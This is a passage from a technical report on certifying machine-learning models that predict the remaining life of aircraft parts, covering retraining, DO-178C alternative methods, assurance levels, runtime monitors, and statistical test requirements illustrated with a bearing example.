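Even the combined figure does not show whether the remaining-life estimates for the 27 removed pumps were accurate. The workshop can reduce this uncertainty by measuring leakage and wear, or by running some of the pumps on a test rig until they reach their limit. For a part whose failure would be dangerous, such as a gear, the airline cannot wait for missed damage to cause a failure. This is another reason to open a sample of the parts that the model classifies as healthy.

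Retraining can make the bias worse. If the developer retrains only on complete histories, the new data will consist mostly of failures the old model missed, and the common faults it caught will gradually become underrepresented.

AC 43-218 calls for reports of two kinds of error. The first is a fault that the monitoring system was certified to identify but did not detect, and that maintenance confirmed. The second is a fault that the system detected but workshop testing did not confirm. Airlines that must have a continuing analysis and surveillance system, the FAA programme for checking that maintenance works, should connect their health monitoring to it. Airlines without one should have an accepted way to report both kinds of error to the FAA and the design approval holder.

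These categories suit fault detection better than prognosis. If a model predicts 200 flights when 40 remain, then corrects itself in time for a removal, its late prediction is a serious error that fits neither category. A pump removed on a correct forecast may also pass its workshop test because it has not failed yet, and could then count as an unconfirmed fault. The airline and the manufacturer should agree in advance on how much wear confirms a prediction, and should record missed faults and the size of late errors.

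### Retraining as a design change

Retraining a model that is fixed before use means replacing it. Agogino and colleagues describe how a developer can train a new static model offline on data gathered in service, then replace the old model with it. Earlier test results and proofs do not automatically apply to the new model because its weights are different.

The Rolls-Royce system automates much of model replacement. It selects new data, retrains, compares the new model with the current one and keeps a record so that engineers can go back to an earlier version. Training only on recent data gave the lowest error for turbine gas temperature and used about 35 per cent less computing time than training on the full history, but it can leave out rare fault patterns that still matter.

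A better overall score is not enough to approve a replacement model. In the coverage example, 34 of the 40 test pumps had normal wear and six had dirty fluid. If the old model misses three pumps with normal wear and the new one misses two with dirty fluid, the new model has fewer misses in total. But it misses a third of the pumps with dirty fluid, while the old one missed none. The developer should compare the versions for each fault type, preferably on new test units.

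ASTM says runtime assurance makes upgrades easier. If trusted safeguards limit what the complex function can do, the developer can change that function after certification with few changes to the approval. This could work for a brake whose wear limit catches any dangerous late prediction, but not for a gear whose safety depends on the model's own miss rate, because the monitor cannot make up for a worse model.

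Retraining the model may also require a change to the monitor. If the developer recalculates μ and Σ from the new training data, the domain test will accept different inputs, so routine retraining could widen the operating domain without anyone deciding to. Any such change to the monitor needs its own review at the monitor's assurance level.

Planners also need a rule for switching from an old model to a new one. If the old model predicts that a pump has 50 flights left and the new one predicts 90, the cautious choice is to use the shorter estimate until someone inspects the pump.

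The authorities have not worked out most of these details. AC 43-218 requires a procedure for analysing the impact of changes to an airline's monitored fleet, but does not mention retraining. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study based on existing standards and expert interviews, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or left to developers and operators. It proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to the certification process. Until the rules are clearer, an applicant would be wise to agree with the authority beforehand on which changes need approval and which tests each new version must pass.

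## Which evidence can replace which test, level by level

Where the usual tests do not fit a trained prognostic model, the applicant has to choose which of these kinds of evidence to offer instead and persuade an authority to accept the substitution. DO-178C already allows some substitutions of this kind for conventional software.

### Alternative methods and formal proof in DO-178C

Under DO-178C, an applicant may propose an "alternative method" of meeting an objective. The applicant must describe the method in the certification plan, explain how it affects the rest of the development work, and give reasons to believe the system will still meet its safety objectives. The applicant can present those reasons as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim to its evidence.

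The alternative methods discussed in the standard include exhaustive input testing, in which the developer of a simple, isolated program tries every possible input. This is feasible for the two-input brake model, but nobody knows the correct output for each input. Product service history is evidence from software already in use. Its value depends on how long people have used the software, whether it changed in that time, how similar the conditions were and how reliably users reported problems.

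DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting a program's failure rate from data gathered during development, because the committee behind it did not trust the available methods. A miss rate measured on worn parts has a firmer basis than such a prediction, but an applicant who presents it as a software failure rate should expect similar scepticism.

DO-333, the supplement on formal proof, allows a developer to replace reviews and some tests with proofs at any assurance level. The proof method must be sound, the developer must justify its assumptions, and tests on the target computer remain necessary. If proofs replace the tests of low-level requirements, the developer must also show, by some means other than structural coverage, that the requirements are complete and the code does nothing beyond them. A trained model seems unlikely to meet this last condition. For example, a developer can prove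 that an estimate never rises as a brake gets thinner, but many networks with that property predict badly.

Automatic landing also offers a precedent for statistical evidence. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a European standard under which an applicant who cannot record each landing in detail may fly at least 46 successful approaches instead. With no failures, 46 approaches show with the required 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. This is encouraging for prognosis, but test cases may take much longer to collect than landing approaches, since a developer may wait months for another worn bearing.

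### The argument for Level D

In their 2022 paper, Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a trained model can meet every applicable objective at Level D without any new standard. Their argument depends on where they place the model in the development process:

1. Engineers train the model as part of system development, before software development begins.
2. The written requirements that they trained it to meet, such as its accuracy, count as both system requirements and high-level software requirements. The two sets therefore agree automatically.
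3. The finished model takes the place of the low-level requirements, and programmers write code from it.
4. Testers check the program against the written requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs.

At Level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage, so the applicant doesn't have to trace the model's weights to requirements or find a meaningful coverage measure. DO-254, the hardware guidance, is similarly lenient at this level. This reasoning applies only to models that stay fixed in service.

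The FAA has accepted a case at this level, for the Collins cruising-altitude network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency recorded the agreed method in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of its technical standard orders (minimum standards for types of equipment).

However, DO-178C demands little at Level D, so a model can meet it and still be wrong. The two-neuron brake network could pass if nobody had written a requirement about worn brakes, such as the earlier limit on estimates below 5 per cent thickness. At Level D, assurance that the model is right therefore depends mostly on the written requirements.

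*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with a scoring system. Reviewers and automated tools score development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. The weighted scores add up to a total out of 100, where 80 to 90 means "Strong Assurance". The researchers tried the method on a network that identifies vehicles in aerial images, and the network's performance fell when they added noise to the images.

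Repeatable checks are useful, especially when a developer retrains a model, but a weighted sum can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, scores of 95, 60, 95 and 95 average 86, even if the 60 is for verification. An applicant would do better to set a minimum score for each activity.

### Two networks for Level C

Level C adds low-level requirements and statement coverage, so the same argument no longer works. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues try to solve this through architecture in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023). Their system reads airport signs from camera images. They assign it Level D if it only informs the pilot, and Level C if it can trigger a warning or automatic braking when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

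The Level C version uses two different networks, each developed to Level D, and a conventional monitor that compares their outputs. If the networks disagree about the sign or its position, the monitor marks the output as invalid. To make shared errors less likely, different people developed the networks in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators.

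Luettig and colleagues doubt that this reasoning carries over from conventional systems, because nobody has proved that learned components stay independent or that a monitor can reliably identify which one is wrong. The sign reader gives some grounds for this doubt, since both sets of images follow the same written list of three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. A condition missing from the list could be missing from both sets.

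The comparison is also fairly loose, because Dmitriev and colleagues chose the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. Two boxes of equal size therefore count as a match if they share just under half of their area. For a safety function, it would be better to base the threshold on the largest safe position error and then measure how often the system is available.

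Predicting a failure too early is safer than predicting it too late, so a prognostic function could use the earlier of two models' predictions. If one model predicts 40 remaining flights and the other 15, the planner can use 15. The function then gives a late prediction only when both models do. If each model independently misses 10 per cent of worn bearings, 1 per cent are missed by both. But if half of each model's misses come from a fault that neither set of records contains, at least 5 per cent are missed by both.

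It is unclear whether EASA would accept two Level D models for a Level C function, since EASA does not relax its requirements merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. A safer plan is to develop at least one model to Level C under EASA's guidance and treat the second as extra protection.

### Overarching Properties

Another approach is to argue from the properties of the finished product. The FAA and NASA have been developing the Overarching Properties as an alternative to DO-178C's long list of objectives. An applicant has to show that a product has all three:

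- **Intent:** the written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what its users need.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

The developer of a brake model who forgot to mention overhauled brakes would fail on intent. A prediction that was late by more than the permitted error would count against correctness. Innocuity concerns the unintended behaviour that structural coverage is meant to reveal.

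*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a study for the FAA, applies the properties to a Level D function close to prognosis. An aircraft's flight data recorder has a backup battery that must power it for ten minutes if the main supply fails. One neural network estimates the battery's charge and another estimates its long-term health, so that maintenance staff can service the battery less often.

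The researchers break each property down into premises that the applicant must support. One premise for correctness, for example, is that the final test data represent the foreseeable operating conditions. At Level D, the researchers drop two premises, including a check that the training data contain no malicious or incorrect examples.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify which part of a network is unnecessary. Paul and colleagues instead ask the applicant to list every way the network could contribute to a hazard and write a requirement to address each one. This is reasonable, but the list may be incomplete, as a coverage table may be.

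They did not generate the evidence for their premises, and the data would have been limited. They trained the health network on three batteries and tested it on a fourth. A single test battery, like a single fatigue test, can show almost nothing about how often a model is wrong.

Luettig and colleagues built a small working system that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft computer and judges whether they are ageing. They made a Level D version for cabin lighting and a Level A version for emergency lighting. Their Level A argument includes "defeaters", which are reasons for doubt that the evidence has not removed. They could not show that the operating domain was complete, that the data represented it or that they had tested enough, and they were unsure whether they had found every source of unintended behaviour. A bearing model with hundreds of inputs will probably leave more doubts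 than this system, because the lights have only a few measurable electrical properties.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) extend the method to a hypothetical Level A system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. They conclude that a network may give a wrong answer to a normal input, and that nothing inside the network can prevent this. Their design therefore has three cameras, each with its own perception system, and the flight computer announces a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

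That check would not catch a mistake that all three networks make. The researchers also list open questions about how to quantify a model's failure probability, test whether data are representative and detect errors in use. These are also the main questions for a prognostic model, so the method is useful for organising a Level A case but does not supply the missing evidence. Both FAA studies are research and do not represent FAA policy.

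### A substitute for each purpose of testing

The table lists the best available substitute for each purpose of requirements-based testing. The last column shows whether an authority accepts that substitute or researchers have only proposed it.

| Purpose of the test | Substitute | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the software meets its requirements | Tests on independent units, counting missed warnings | An upper limit on the miss rate for similar units | Very low miss rates; faults outside the sample | D: the FAA accepted test results for Collins. C: EASA guidance |
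| Show that the tests cover every requirement | Records and results for each listed fault and condition | No listed case lacks evidence | Faults that nobody listed | D: ordinary review, as Dmitriev and colleagues argue. C: EASA guidance |
| Show that the software handles abnormal inputs | Input checks, fault injection and local proofs | Acceptable behaviour for the simulated faults and near the test records | Other regions; bad inputs that look normal | D: ordinary robustness tests. C: EASA guidance |
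| Reveal unintended behaviour | Sensitivity tests, proofs of monotonicity, a second model | The model has the stated properties; the two models agree | Behaviour that no stated property covers; shared errors | D: DO-178C has no such objective. C: proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues. A: hypothetical case by Paul and colleagues |
| Show that the program works on the target computer | None needed; ordinary tests and a comparison with the original model | The aircraft runs the model that the developers trained | Whether the model predicts well | A to D: DO-178C |

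Most of the entries stop at Level C because EASA's guidance and the draft joint standard stop there. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committees have not agreed on even initial guidance for the two highest levels.

The step from Level D to Level C also looks different in EASA's guidance. Luettig and colleagues found that the number of objectives in the guidance varies much less with the level than in DO-178C. Some important objectives do not apply at Level D, including the generalisation bounds and a check that the data suit the operating domain. Levels A and B have the same objectives, and Level C differs from them mainly in how independent the checks must be. A developer who has met the Level C objectives has therefore done much of the work listed for Level A, but nobody has agreed that this work is enough.

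### Whether monitoring can replace testing

One argument for skipping most testing of the model is that a good runtime monitor can catch the model's misses. Suppose the safety assessment allows a function to miss one damaged bearing in 1,000, and the model alone misses one in 20. The function meets the limit if the monitor catches at least 98 per cent of the model's misses. If the monitor is independent, the model may also qualify for a lower assurance level.

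But the developer now has to show that the monitor catches 98 per cent of the damaged bearings that the model misses. By the usual calculation, the monitor would have to catch all of 149 such bearings. If the model misses one damaged bearing in 20, the developer would need to test about 2,980 to find those 149. Testing the whole function directly would take 2,995, so the monitor saves almost no testing.

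A monitor saves testing only if engineers can establish its performance in another way. They can do this for a brake because it has a conventional wear limit. For a bearing with no direct measure of damage, they could corrupt good records to create errors for the monitor to catch, but this would test the monitor only on errors that someone had thought of.

The lighting system shows that a monitor can catch some errors and miss others. Without the monitor, the network for identifying lights classified every motor and empty socket as some type of light, usually with complete confidence. The monitor, a second network that checks for unfamiliar inputs, caught these cases but accepted a new type of green light whose electrical behaviour resembled that of a blue one.

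A monitor's records can become evidence about the model if the airline compares them with workshop findings. This evidence is a form of service history, so it is available only after the function enters service. Until then, monitoring mostly reduces the harm a wrong model can do.

### One bearing model in three uses

Suppose a company has trained a model to estimate the remaining life of a type of roller bearing. Damage becomes detectable 300 hours before the bearing fails.

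- **Advice:** the bearing is in an aircraft generator, and mechanics still inspect it every 100 hours.
- **Stretched inspection:** the bearing is in the same generator, but the airline now inspects it every 500 hours. The loss of the generator is a major failure condition, and the maintenance working group has classed it as operational, not as a safety matter.
- **Sole source:** the bearing is in a helicopter's main gearbox, its failure would be catastrophic, and there is no other check.

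In the table, "guidance" marks what FAA or EASA documents ask for. "Judgement" marks an inference from the evidence that no authority has endorsed.

| Evidence | Advice | Stretched inspection | Sole source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | None | Design approval for credit, then authorisation for the airline | Design approval for credit | Guidance |
| Assurance level | None set | C | A, or B if damage is demonstrably rare | Guidance on severity; judgement for the generator |
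| Damaged bearings tested without a miss | Enough to show that the advice is useful | At least 11, preferably 29 | 29,956 | Judgement, from the probability limits |
| Data coverage | Common faults | Every fault for which the airline relies on the model | The same, plus a strong case that the list is complete | Guidance in principle; judgement on the amount |
| Proofs | Optional | Robustness and monotonicity around the test bearings | The same, over as much of the domain as possible | Judgement; EASA accepts proofs as partial evidence |
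| Monitoring and fallback | A log of estimates and findings | Data and domain checks, with a return to 100-hour inspections | An independent means of detecting the damage | Guidance on missing data; judgement on the rest |

Although advice needs no approval, the airline should test the model on bearings outside the training data, because too many false alerts would waste the mechanics' time. Mechanics may also look less carefully at a bearing that the model has classified as healthy. The airline can avoid this by withholding the model's estimate until the mechanics have recorded their findings, which also keeps the findings independent of the model for use in later tests.

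With the stretched inspection, as in the chip detector example, 40 per cent of damaged bearings would fail before the next inspection. If damage begins at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and the limit is 10⁻⁵, the model may miss p of the damaged bearings, where

10⁻⁴ × p × 0.4 ≤ 10⁻⁵, so p ≤ 0.25.

Testing the model on eleven damaged bearings without a miss would show this with 95 per cent confidence. But the calculation assumes that the inspection can find damage that the model misses. If both depend on metal in the oil, both could miss a damaged bearing that sheds little metal. Leaving the inspection out of the calculation is safer, but it lowers the limit on p to 0.1 and raises the required sample to 29.

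The airline can collect these bearings while it uses the model only for advice. With two generators per aircraft, the 50-aircraft fleet from the pump example would produce about 30 damaged bearings a year. However, mechanics who inspect every 100 hours will find the damage long before failure, so the records will contain little data from the last 200 hours before failure. The airline could count a miss whenever the model has raised no alert by the time a mechanic finds the damage. This is strict, but it avoids assuming that an alert would have come later. The airline could also run some of the removed bearings on a test rig until they fail.

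If gearbox damage begins at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, as in the earlier gear example, the model must miss no more than one damaged bearing in 10,000. Testing this directly would take 29,956 damaged bearings, or about three billion flight hours. Proofs cannot replace these tests, because they do not show when a real bearing will fail. The argument from Overarching Properties cannot replace them either, because it relies on another part of the system to catch the model's errors, and this system has no such part.

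So an applicant should not propose the model as the sole source for this bearing. With an independent inspection, or a conventional Level A monitor alongside a Level C model, the model would no longer be the sole source. The remaining option is to redesign the gearbox so that a bearing failure is no longer catastrophic, in line with the Norwegian accident board's recommendation.
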